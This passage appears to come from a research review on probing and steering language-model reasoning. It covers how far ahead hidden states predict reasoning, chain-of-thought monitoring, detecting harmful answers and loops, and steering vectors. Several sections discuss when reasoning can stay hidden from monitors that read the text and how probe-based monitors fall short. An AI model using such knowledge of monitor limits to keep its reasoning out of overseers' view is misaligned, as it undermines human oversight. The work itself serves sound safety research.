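The third design removed this shortcut. The rejected branch now split in two, with one side leading to a reward and the other to a dead end, and a second version of each puzzle swapped the reward and the dead end. The lines that differed came after both candidate names, so the candidates' hidden states were identical in the two versions. The probe could identify the side that led to the reward only from the state just before the reply.

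The probe was right 52.1% of the time, not significantly different from the 50% expected by chance (p = 0.18). But it identified the state that followed the chosen letter, from twelve candidates, in 89% of cases, and the continuation of the chosen branch in 76%. So the probe worked this time, at least for information about the chosen branch.

When the differing lines came before the candidate names, accuracy on the rejected branch rose to 70%. The candidates' hidden states could then reflect which side led to the reward. The model may have computed this information while reading the rules and left it at those tokens instead of carrying it to the last token. Sion warns against comparing the two conditions directly because they differ in other ways, and treats all results from this design as exploratory.

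The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The codes that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used summarise hidden states across the whole prompt, while Sion's strictest test depended on what one state added. The unused paths in the path-finding task were correct answers that the model could have given, but those in Sion's puzzles belonged to an option that the model had reason to discard. The path-finding models had also trained only on that task.

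Sion stresses that failing to detect information doesn't show that it is absent. The 95% interval for the 52.1% result runs from 48.0 to 55.7%, so a strong signal of the kind this probe can read is unlikely, but a weak one is still possible. Sion decided not to run a follow-up with about 600 groups of puzzles, which would have had only a 35% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed.

### Controls for a claim about horizon

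A claim that a model looks ahead *n* tokens and no further needs most of the following controls.

1. Researchers should name the target, because a horizon for exact tokens can be much shorter than one for the final answer or the content of the next step.
2. They should compare the probe with token frequencies and with a strong reader of the same text, such as a probe on another model's hidden states.
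3. They should estimate the ceiling by resampling, preferably with hundreds of continuations from each point. If the probe's accuracy falls only as fast as the ceiling does, the decline isn't evidence of a limit in the model.
4. The probe should be able to detect similar information that is known to be present, at the same positions. Planting a weak signal, as Han and colleagues did, also shows how faint a trace the probe could find.
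5. At least one probe should read hidden states from earlier tokens as well as the current one.
6. The target shouldn't follow from the prompt or the model's choice by a shortcut such as elimination. Pairs of prompts that differ only in the relevant fact are a good way to check this.
7. The test should use unseen questions and the right level for chance. In Sion's paired puzzles, a probe that guesses but always gives opposite answers to the two versions gets both right half the time, not a quarter of the time. Sion's original threshold would have counted such a probe as a success.
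8. The tasks should include some that reward look-ahead and some that don't, with wording that varies. Otherwise, formulaic text can make the horizon look long, as it probably did for Tele-Lens on Parity and Cycle.

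## What short foresight means for monitoring reasoning

If hidden states reveal only the next few steps of a model's reasoning, two conclusions about monitoring seem to follow, though each is misleading for some tasks. First, reading the text is worthwhile, because a model that can't hold a long plan in its hidden states has to write hard reasoning down, where people or other models can check it. Second, monitors that read hidden states can't detect exact steps far in advance, so they have to run throughout the response and look for coarse outcomes, such as a harmful answer or an endless loop.

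### Why hard reasoning has to reach the text

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue for the first conclusion from the architecture, without using probes. A transformer's layers limit how many sequential steps it can take between written tokens, so a longer computation has to pass some intermediate results through the text.

Other architectures weaken this argument. In a recurrent network, a layer's computation for one token builds on the same layer's result for the token before, so a hidden computation can grow longer as the text does. With *L* layers, vectors of *D* numbers and *T* tokens, opaque serial depth grows at most in proportion to

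transformer: *L* (log *T* + log *D*)

recurrent network: (*L* + *T*) log *D*

For a network the size of Qwen3-32B and a chain of 7,000 tokens, the second expression is about 54 times the first. This ratio is only illustrative because the formulas leave out constant factors. Depth also rises sharply if a model feeds its last hidden state back in place of a token, and it has no limit if the model keeps a lasting memory that people can't read.

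*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a text-diffusion model, which departs less from the usual design and produces a readable draft at each of several refinement steps. It concludes that the model keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning, but that future models that reason in hidden states may not.

Even in a transformer, the argument shows that long computations pass through tokens, but people may not be able to understand those tokens. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as a break in the hidden computation if the model first learned to produce such tokens from human-readable material, has gained no new kinds of output since, and still treats its tokens as human-readable material. Reinforcement learning doesn't change which tokens count as breaks, even if it makes the reasoning illegible. They therefore recommend reporting depth alongside direct tests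 of how well monitors work.

This argument depends on a limit on what a model *can* do without writing. Probes show what a model has computed at a particular point when it is free to write, so the short horizons they find add little to the argument. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that tests requiring an immediate answer measure how much reasoning a model could do invisibly, not how much it does. Some models write out steps they don't need. The tests also give only a lower bound on what a model could do invisibly, since being forced to answer briefly may be unfamiliar to it.

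Whether a model's text is guaranteed to contain its reasoning depends on how much the model can reason without writing. GPT-6 Astra can chain ten lookups before it writes anything, so reasoning of that length no longer has to appear in its text. But Redwood Research attributes most of the gains in capability since GPT-4 to written reasoning, so current models probably still do their hardest reasoning in the text.

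### Where the text is least informative

A model may not need written steps to answer an easy question or make a coarse decision, such as whether to call a tool. In those cases, its text may not show how it reached the result.

Harmful requests are an important case, because recognising one usually takes little reasoning. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, studied seven reasoning models from the Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families. In 3 to 12% of responses, depending on the model and dataset, the reasoning and the answer didn't match, for example when harmless-looking reasoning came before a harmful answer. Some of these mismatches may be labelling errors, since an automatic classifier judged what was harmful.

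Three language models also read the reasoning and predicted whether the answer would be harmful. The best of the three had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.88, depending on which model wrote the reasoning. Probes trained on the hidden states behind each model's own responses reached 0.93 to 0.97. But the probes had learned from labelled examples what the classifier counts as harmful, and the three language models had no such training.

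Training can make a model much better at predicting behavior from text. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) tried to predict from a single response how often a model would repeat its answer on a rerun. They ran each prompt ten times to measure this rate, then trained a copy of the model to predict it from the prompt, reasoning and answer. For Qwen3.5-2B, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the measured rates. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 read the same responses without training on this task and reached only 0.22 and 0.27.

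Variations on the experiment with a second model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, show where the information was.

| Predictor of how often OLMo repeats its answer | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Trained copy of OLMo, given prompt, reasoning and answer | 0.568 |
| Same, without the reasoning | 0.316 |
| Same network trained from random parameters, given everything | 0.477 |
| Small predictor on OLMo's unchanged hidden states | 0.475 |

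The reasoning clearly helped. The network that started from random parameters learned only from the tokens, yet it did as well as the small predictor that used OLMo's hidden states. Much of the information is therefore in the written tokens, even though capable language models don't extract it when they read the tokens as ordinary English.

However, the trained predictor works less well on unfamiliar material. On a type of factual claim absent from its training data, its correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.22 for GPT-5.4 and 0.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. On a logic dataset it had not seen, its correlation was 0.005 until Levy and colleagues trained it further.

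In a second task, the predictor estimated how much removing each part of a prompt would change the answer. Leaving out the reasoning lowered the correlation only from 0.723 to 0.714, although the paper reports that it substantially hurt both tasks. The reasoning helped the predictor judge how stable an answer was, but it added almost no information about which parts of the prompt the answer depended on.

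Text monitors should have an advantage on harder questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) argues this for physics problems at the limit of what models can solve, and tests whether a monitor can find the first error in a written argument even when the conclusion looks acceptable. It keeps each reasoning chain fixed while varying the monitoring conditions, because a monitor that predicts success across many questions may only be detecting which questions are hard. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more, whatever their post-training. This is encouraging for text monitoring, although a model may follow steps it did not need.

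### Lead time and false alarms

The value of a monitor that reads hidden states depends partly on its lead time, the number of tokens between its alarm and the event it warns of. Suppose, as an illustration, that a model writes 50 tokens a second. A probe that can predict eight tokens ahead then gives

8 ÷ 50 = 0.16 seconds

of warning. A person can't react that fast, but software can pause the model. In most reasoning, though, a slightly late alarm costs only the few tokens written in the meantime. Lead time matters more if the model is about to do something irreversible, such as delete a file, and even then a developer can hold back the command until a monitor has checked it. Predicting exact words eight tokens ahead therefore gains little over reading them as they appear.

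Running at every token also gives a probe many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of tokens, a harmless chain of 7,000 tokens will contain on average

7,000 × 0.001 = 7

false alarms. If the errors were independent, 99.9% of harmless chains would have at least one. To keep that share to 5%, the error rate per token would have to be about 0.0007%. Real errors tend to cluster, because neighbouring hidden states are similar, so they would affect fewer chains. But an error rate per token still says little about how often an alarm would interrupt the model.

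*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) argues that any claim about alarms must state how far ahead the warning applies and what unit the errors are counted over. For example, a monitor that wrongly stops 5% of single attempts will stop about 40% of harmless runs of ten independent attempts. The paper reports two tests, specified in advance, of monitors for agents built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Neither test met a preset requirement for supporting evidence, so the paper rejects the alarm claims, but the tests were too limited for it to conclude that such monitors fail in general.

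### Warning of a loop before it starts

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) tested lead time on a failure with a clear starting point. Language models sometimes fall into a loop and repeat themselves until they run out of tokens. The researchers sampled responses of up to 4,096 tokens from three open models, and reviewers checked by hand where each loop in the test set began.

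They trained linear probes to give high scores from 256 tokens before a loop onwards. They set each probe's threshold so that no more than 5% of healthy responses in a separate validation set raised an alarm. Limiting false alarms per response avoids the problem with rates per token. The table gives the results for probes on the models' own hidden states.

| Result | Apertus 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B |
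|---|---|---|---|
| Loops in the test | 116 | 284 | 315 |
| Loops that raised an alarm | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| First alarm came before the loop | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Same, best untrained rule | 30% | 36% | 20% |
| Same, random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Median first alarm | 172 tokens before | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |

The Mistral probe detected nearly every loop, but usually too late to prevent it. The probes on Apertus and Llama usually gave a warning before the loop began, and their median lead was about three seconds at 50 tokens a second. The untrained rules, which measured repetition in the text or the model's confidence in each token, gave barely more early warnings than chance.

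A weak probe probably doesn't explain the Mistral result. De Negri and colleagues also adapted the layers below the probe to make any signal easier to read, but this raised the share of early warnings to only 39%. They suggest the signal may be weak or absent until the loop begins.

The usual scores don't show these differences. A rule that only checks whether a response has reached the length limit can't give any warning, but it had an AUROC of about 0.999 for all three models because every looping response reaches the limit. De Negri and colleagues compare this to a hospital system for predicting sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.87 over all predictions, but 0.62 over those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis and 0.47 over those made before doctors had begun to respond.

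Loops are also rare enough that false alarms matter at the 5% level. Of every 1,000 Llama responses in the test, about 78 looped. The probe gave early warning of about 46 of these and raised about 50 false alarms. That many false alarms may be acceptable if the software only pauses the model and resamples a few sentences, but the probe would be a poor basis for discarding whole responses.

Part of the early warning may come from response length. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually began after the point where a healthy response would have ended, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting that a response had run too long. On programming and medical questions, which the probes had not been trained on, the share of early warnings fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral. False alarms also fell, to under 1%, so the old threshold was stricter than necessary for this material and probably delayed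 some alarms.

These tests suggest that hidden-state monitors should look for coarse outcomes. A lead of 137 tokens is far longer than the horizon for predicting exact words, and the probe didn't have to predict which words the model would repeat. But the Mistral results show that even a coarse outcome may not be readable in advance.

### Following a probe's score through the reasoning

A monitor that runs throughout the reasoning produces a series of scores, which Chrabąszcz and colleagues call a probe trajectory. They tested whether this series predicts a model's behaviour better than a single score.

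How the probe combines tokens turned out to matter a great deal. When it read only the latest hidden state, its score moved by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers got a steadier score by converting each hidden state into another vector **z** and keeping the largest value so far of each number in it:

**m***ₜ* = max(**z**₁, **z**₂, …, **z***ₜ*)

The probe then takes **m***ₜ* as input. Averaged over models and training methods, its AUROC for harmful answers was 0.93, compared with 0.72 using the last hidden state alone. A monitor therefore has to use earlier states too, as with the probes for DeepSeek-R1's answers.

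The probes may be recognising harmful content rather than a decision to produce it. Some were trained only on texts that the researchers inserted into a fixed question about whether the text was harmful, yet they predicted the models' own harmful answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.97. This may not matter for a monitor, as long as it flags the harm before the answer appears. Hidden states also help when the written reasoning is misleading, but the probes caught only about 40% of the cases where the reasoning and the answer didn't match, when allowed to flag 5% of harmless responses.

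The researchers then trained a second classifier on features of the whole trajectory, such as its trend, its variability and where it ended. In the 34 comparisons where the single score had an AUROC below 0.70, the classifier's AUROC was 0.22 higher on average. Some of this gain doesn't require the trajectory. For Gemma 4 12B on one safety dataset, the single score had an AUROC of 0.31, which is worse than guessing, but reversing it would give 0.69. A classifier trained on trajectories from a different dataset reached 0.80. The trajectory therefore added information, but the gain was 0.11 over the reversed score, compared with 0.49 over the original.

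The signal also developed differently for the two outcomes. Predictions of harmful answers improved steadily as the model wrote more, while predictions of wrong answers to mathematics problems were nearly as good after 5% of the reasoning as at the end. That would give a very long lead time, but the predictions were weak. The single-score probes had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76 on the MATH problems, and the study did not compare them with a predictor given only the question. As with earlier probes for success, the early signal may mostly reflect how hard the problem is.

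The same doubt applies to *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar, 2026). In that study, a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 attempted 200 AIME problems. In 38% of cases, the model was still reasoning when it reached the 10,000-token limit, and it almost never got these problems right. An early warning could have saved most of the computation spent on those cases.

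After 50 tokens, a linear probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.615 which chains would fail to finish. A classifier that used repetition in the text and the model's uncertainty about the next token scored 0.541. The probe's score didn't improve over the next 250 tokens, and its advantage over the classifier across all positions tested was not statistically significant (p = 0.063).

The classifier didn't include the difficulty of the problem, which would have been a stronger baseline. AIME problems get harder through the exam. In an earlier run on the same 200 problems, 41 of the 87 unfinished chains came from the last third of the exam, but only 18 of the 113 finished ones did. Simply flagging every problem from the last third would have given an AUROC of

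(1 + 41/87 − 18/113) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.66

This score is higher than the probe's and requires no hidden states. Oladri and colleagues found a signal 50 tokens into the chain, but there is no evidence that it contains more information than the question does.

### Judging a chain by a few positions

Xu and colleagues used Tele-Lens to estimate whether a finished chain of thought had reached the right answer. The usual methods average the model's uncertainty over every token, which may obscure the few tokens that matter if most are routine local steps. They compare a chain of thought to a barrel, which can hold water only up to the height of its shortest stave.

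For their trained 7B model, they averaged the probe's confidence over the five positions where it predicted the final answer most confidently. The table compares this average with the best whole-chain average, which measured how far the next-token probabilities were from uniform. The scores are AUROCs for separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Task | Whole-chain average | Five probe readings |
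|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Zebra | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| MMLU | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| GPQA | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MuSR | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Average of nine tasks | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The improvement is substantial on most tasks, but the selected positions cluster near the end of the chain, where the model has usually worked out its answer. The method can therefore help decide whether to trust a finished response, but it can't detect a mistake early enough to save much reasoning. It also doesn't test the barrel comparison, because it selects the positions where the probe is most confident rather than the weakest points.

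Xu and colleagues did examine the weakest points in a second experiment, on Qwen3-32B, which needed no probe. They selected the 100 tokens where the model was least certain, from chains that averaged more than 7,000 tokens. With entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty about the next token, this selection raised the average AUROC over eight tasks from 0.72 to 0.75. AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.90 on Zebra but fell from 0.92 to 0.70 on MATH, although Xu and colleagues say the selection has no negative impact.

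Qwen3-32B gets nearly 98% of the MATH problems right, so the score on a 500-problem test depends on about a dozen wrong answers, and chance could explain part of the fall. But a related measure, based on how unlikely each written token was, hardly changed on MATH (0.93 to 0.92). Concentrating on a few tokens thus seems to be safe for some measures and tasks but not others, and a developer would have to test it on their own measure and task before relying on it in a monitor.

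### Skipping reasoning that isn't needed

Xu and colleagues also used the early gist of an answer to decide whether a model needed to reason at all. They let it write five tokens of reasoning and used the probe to assign a probability *pᵢ* to each of the 20 tokens that could stand for an answer. They then calculated

*H* = −(Σ*ᵢ* *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*) ÷ log 20

which is 0 if the probe is certain of one answer and 1 if it considers all 20 equally likely. If *H* fell below 0.1 at any of these early positions, they stopped the reasoning and had the model answer directly.

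| Task | Qwen3-32B, chains skipped | Trained 7B model, chains skipped |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 16.2% | 40.2% |
| MMLU | 12.4% | 30.4% |
| QuALITY | 3.2% | 55.6% |
| GPQA | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| Parity and Cycle | 0% | 0% |
| Average of twelve tasks | 2.8% | 13.3% |
| Change in average accuracy | −0.03 points | −0.47 points |

The method never skipped the reasoning on Parity or Cycle, where the models need it. But the paper's introduction pairs the 16.2% for Qwen3-32B on the best task with an accuracy loss of 0.03 points averaged over all twelve tasks. On average, the method skipped only 2.8% of Qwen3-32B's chains.

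The saving in text is smaller still, because the skipped questions mostly have short chains. Even if the skipped chains were of average length for their task, skipping them would reduce Qwen3-32B's text over the twelve tasks by less than 1%. The method also requires a fixed set of possible answers, and Xu and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

Limiting the reasoning may save more than skipping it. The distilled model that Oladri and colleagues tested kept at least 95% of its accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 when its reasoning was limited to 256 tokens, though the estimate for MATH-500 is very uncertain. The limit applied only to the section marked as thinking, so the model could have continued reasoning in its answer.

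Either approach leaves less text for a monitor to read. This makes it only slightly harder to judge whether an answer is correct on questions the model can answer directly, since the reasoning there often only confirms the result. It could have a larger effect on detecting harmful answers, because the probes that Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained became more accurate as the reasoning went on.

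## What short foresight means for steering reasoning

When a monitor predicts a bad outcome, software can stop the response, or it can edit the hidden states and let the model continue. Probing suggests that coarse properties of the reasoning should be easier to edit than specific steps. Before the reasoning starts, a hidden state often holds coarse properties, such as a leaning towards one answer or the difficulty of the question, and an edit could push these up or down. It rarely holds the exact steps, so there is usually no signal for a particular later step that an edit could strengthen or reverse.

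Probes can't show how editing a hidden state will affect the model's reasoning, because an edit can add information that the state never held. Researchers have to make the edits and see what the model writes.

### How to make and check a steering vector

A steering vector is usually the difference between two averages of hidden states, like the one Esakkiraja and colleagues used to flip tool calls. If a state had only two numbers, and the average was (3, 1) before "yes" answers and (1, 2) before "no" answers, the steering vector would be (2, −1). Researchers add a multiple of this vector to the hidden states at a chosen layer and one or more token positions.

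Any large enough push can damage a model's reasoning, and a model that is only guessing will change about half its answers to yes-or-no questions. A good control is therefore a random vector of the same length as the steering vector and at right angles to it, such as (1, 2) in this example.

How well a vector steers the model also depends on which hidden states are averaged to make it. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports that, on a fact-completion task, vectors made from states just before the answer steered reliably, while those made from the answer's own tokens were much weaker.

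### Flipping an answer

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) studied five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four yes-or-no tasks. One question was whether a sentence about a soldier using an iPhone at Iwo Jima contains an anachronism. A linear probe predicted the final answer from the hidden state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", before the model had written any reasoning.

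The researchers also tested how easily the models' answers changed. For 50 correct responses per model and task, they replaced the reasoning with either an ellipsis or a similar argument that implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range over the five models.

| Task | Probe's AUROC | Answer changed, reasoning removed | Answer changed, reasoning made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | 2 to 14% | 52 to 78% |
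| Acceptable behaviour | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0 to 2% | 10 to 38% |
| Plausible sports sentences | 0.81 to 0.96 | 10 to 52% | 16 to 54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0 to 20% | 18 to 40% |

On anachronisms, the probe was almost perfect and the models seldom needed their reasoning, yet a wrong argument changed more than half of the answers. So even when a probe can read an answer early, the model may still change it. The high AUROC also has no text-only baseline for comparison, and a reader can guess the answer from the text alone when it mentions an iPhone in the Second World War.

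To steer the models, Cox and colleagues added the difference between the "yes" and "no" averages at every token the model wrote. For every model and task, this flipped correct answers more often than adding a random direction did. The gap was widest in the two largest models, mainly because random directions flipped fewer of their answers.

GPT-5-mini then judged the reasoning in responses that had flipped. Some contained invented facts, such as when a model steered towards "yes" wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, the model stated true facts but ignored them. For example, one response said that limes were the cheapest fruit, then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

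The paper focuses on these two patterns, but they may not be the most common. In a random sample of 200 judged responses, 47 invented facts to support the answer and 40 ignored true ones, while 108 made false statements and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Such incoherent responses became more common as the steering got stronger, so many of the flips may come from damaged reasoning. The random control shows that damage doesn't explain all of them.

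The edits also covered the tokens where the model wrote its answer, so they may simply have favoured one answer word over the other, as Cox and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiment shows that a direction found before the reasoning can change the answer, but not that the state before the reasoning normally determines it.

Steering hardly worked on GPT-OSS-20B, the one reasoning model in the study. It flipped few more answers than the random control, even on anachronisms, where the probe's AUROC was above 0.9. The study suggests that reasoning models depend more on what they write. That may be true for answers to questions, but steering changed tool calls in two other reasoning models.

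### Changing the length of the reasoning

In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction in the hidden states that controls how long a model reasons. They used Alibaba's QwQ-32B and four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Linear probes on the hidden state at the marker that opens the reasoning predicted the number of reasoning tokens on MATH problems with a correlation above 0.8. But MATH has five levels of difficulty and models write more on harder problems, so the probes may mostly have detected difficulty.

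The researchers also used difficulty to build the steering vector, subtracting the average state for the easiest level from the average for each harder level. The four resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction and were longer for harder levels. The researchers averaged these vectors, multiplied the result by a strength λ, and added it at every layer and every token. The table shows the effect on reasoning tokens (listed first) and accuracy (second) when three of the distilled models answered GPQA science questions.

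| λ | 7B model | 14B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1,022 / 5.7% | 886 / 15.4% | 266 / 17.4% |
| −0.1 | 5,251 / 22.3% | 3,910 / 23.2% | 1,613 / 19.1% |
| 0 | 6,998 / 33.9% | 6,366 / 50.8% | 5,881 / 55.8% |
| 0.1 | 7,876 / 40.2% | 5,927 / 51.6% | 6,810 / 59.8% |
| 0.2 | 8,380 / 40.3% | 5,137 / 50.2% | 7,274 / 54.3% |

A vector made from mathematics problems changed the length of reasoning about science. Negative steering greatly shortened the reasoning, but accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The models must often have failed to give a usable answer, so shorter reasoning can't be the only cause of the drop. Positive steering helped the 7B model, helped the 32B model only at moderate strength, and shortened the 14B model's reasoning. On three sets of mathematics problems, moderate positive steering raised average accuracy by 0.5 to 2.4 points,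 depending on the model.

Sheng and colleagues substantially reduced the number of reasoning tokens on easy questions (MMLU and the easiest MATH problems) with little loss of accuracy.

Negative steering made the marker that ends the reasoning more likely, but changing that marker's score directly was a poor substitute. When the researchers doubled the score in the 7B model, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 92% to 56%, and the text after the reasoning grew from about 390 tokens to 5,800. The steering vector therefore does more than move the stopping point. Perhaps it makes the model treat a question as harder or easier than it is.

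### A single edit before the answer

Mehrafarin and Konstas changed only one hidden state per question, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Their method has four steps:

1. Have the model reason step by step, and store the hidden state of every token it writes.
2. Give it the same question with an instruction to answer immediately. Replace the last hidden state of this prompt with each stored state in turn, and record which ones lead to the correct answer.
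3. Average the states that worked (*c*₊) and the states that failed (*c*₋), and compute the direction *d* = *c*₊ − 0.5*c*₋.
4. Rotate the last hidden state of the immediate-answer prompt until it points along *d*, keeping its length the same, and let the model write.

The table gives average accuracy and the number of tokens written over 25 tasks.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
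| Immediate answer | 46%, 1 token | 52%, 1 token |
| Written reasoning | 69%, 197 tokens | 77%, 245 tokens |
| Rotation towards the question's own direction | 85%, 19 tokens | 86%, 19 tokens |
| Rotation towards the task's average direction | 46%, 8 tokens | 50%, 15 tokens |

The third row shows better answers with a tenth of the text, but step 2 uses the answer key. In 22 of the 25 tasks, the answer is a letter or one of two words, so a stored state can count as a success just because it makes the model write the right letter or word. The average of such states may therefore encode the answer itself.

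The choice of layer supports this suspicion. When the researchers rotated towards *c*₊ alone, Qwen did best at layer 27, with 85%. Qwen has 28 layers, so if the numbering starts at 0, as is usual in code, layer 27 is the last. An edit there can affect later text only through the first token the model writes, and on a multiple-choice question that token can be the answer.

The arithmetic tasks are better evidence that one edit can trigger useful reasoning. On multi-step arithmetic, Llama got almost nothing right when it answered immediately, 66% with full reasoning, and 82% after the rotation, when it wrote short calculations averaging 55 tokens. But choosing the edit required a full chain of thought and tests of well over a hundred stored states per question, so the method saves no computation. When Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a predictor to find the direction from the prompt alone, accuracy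 stayed at the level of immediate answers. Llama can solve most of these questions with a short calculation, but there is no sign that it has worked out that calculation by the end of the prompt.

### Early, late and repeated edits

Repeating an edit at every token can make it less effective. When Mehrafarin and Konstas rotated the hidden state towards *c*₊ once, accuracy was 80% for Llama and 82% for Qwen. When they applied the same rotation at every token, accuracy fell to 6% for both. Weaker repeated rotations reached at most 53% for Llama and 59% for Qwen. A calculation probably needs a different hidden state at each step, and rotating towards the same target every time prevents this. Repeated edits are better suited to properties that should stay the same throughout, such as a leaning towards "yes" or a tendency to keep reasoning.

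*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compares early and late edits. The researchers told Llama 3.1 8B to answer GSM8K problems without explanation, then strengthened one sparse-autoencoder feature at the first token only. Accuracy rose from 24.5% to 73.3%, close to the 79.3% the model reached when asked to reason. Strengthening random features gave 26.1%. The effect almost disappeared when they edited a later token instead. With ten features, the effect faded more slowly as the edit moved later, but earlier edits still worked better.

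The edit worked best at the first token because that was where the response branched into either an immediate answer or an explanation. On one problem, the model's most likely opening tokens included numbers and a dollar sign without the edit, while the most likely one with the edit was "Let", which begins an explanation. Once the model has written a number, it has often given its answer, and there is little left to steer. This result doesn't show that early edits are better in a long chain of reasoning with many branches.

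An early edit also fails if the model doesn't use information from the edited position. When Maar and colleagues steered at the line break of a couplet, the rhyme changed only in some models, and only at some middle layers. It may at least be possible to tell early whether steering will succeed or do damage. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) used the hidden states of the first few tokens to predict whether steering towards a concept would work, with an F1 score of about 0.7.

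### Steering at the forks

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, looked for the places where a chain of reasoning might fork. They had Qwen3-8B write over a million tokens on AIME problems and calculated the entropy of each next-token distribution. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, which means one token was almost certain. 20% were above 0.672, which is just under the entropy of an even choice between two tokens (0.693). The tokens with the highest average entropy were words such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which open a new part of the argument. Word endings and parts of formulas had the lowest averages.

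To test whether these tokens direct the reasoning, the researchers changed the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. Lowering it for the high-entropy tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it for the other tokens. The researchers also trained Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning. When they updated the model only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, it scored 7.7 points higher on AIME 2024 and 11.0 points higher on AIME 2025 than when they updated it on all tokens. Training on only the other 80% made results much worse.

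These experiments changed sampling and training, not hidden states, so they only suggest where steering might work. High entropy at a token also doesn't guarantee that the choice of token affects the later reasoning. A model may be uncertain between "thus" and "so" even though both lead to the same next step. Bigelow and colleagues, however, found by resampling that an opening parenthesis could change the answer.

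The case for editing near forks rests mainly on how choices accumulate. Suppose a chain passes 14 forks before the step that a developer wants to control, and an early edit makes the model 90% likely to take the intended branch at each one. The chance that it takes all 14 is

0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.23

An edit just before the last fork avoids most of this loss. A final answer is less fragile because many different paths can lead to it. An early edit might also influence distant forks, since later tokens can still attend to the edited state. But probe results give little reason to expect that influence to be precise.

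Researchers have tested some local edits. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) added a vector to every token of a written step that contained an error, which could make the model follow the error to a wrong answer. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) steered the last token of a sentence proposing an answer, where a model either backtracks or continues. Both edits control how a model treats something it has already written, but they don't determine the content of the next step.

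| Aim of the edit | Where researchers edited | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model reason before answering | First written token | Tested |
| Correct a short answer | Last prompt token | Tested, but with the answer key |
| Flip a yes-or-no answer | Every written token | Tested |
| Change the length of a long chain | Every token | Tested, but not as one early edit |
| Make the model use or ignore a written step | All tokens of that step | Tested |
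| Choose the content of a later step | Just before a fork | Inferred from probing, entropy and resampling |

Even if we knew which position to edit, we would still need to find the right direction. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters to combine six numbers into a target, backtracking from dead ends. Linear probes predicted whether the search would succeed, with an AUROC of about 0.94 near the end. The researchers then built steering vectors for many positions and parts of the network, using these probes, differences between averages, and direct optimisation towards correct answers. None consistently improved the model's reasoning. A general signal that the search is on track doesn't specify which two numbers to combine next, and an edit would probably have to supply that information to control a particular step.
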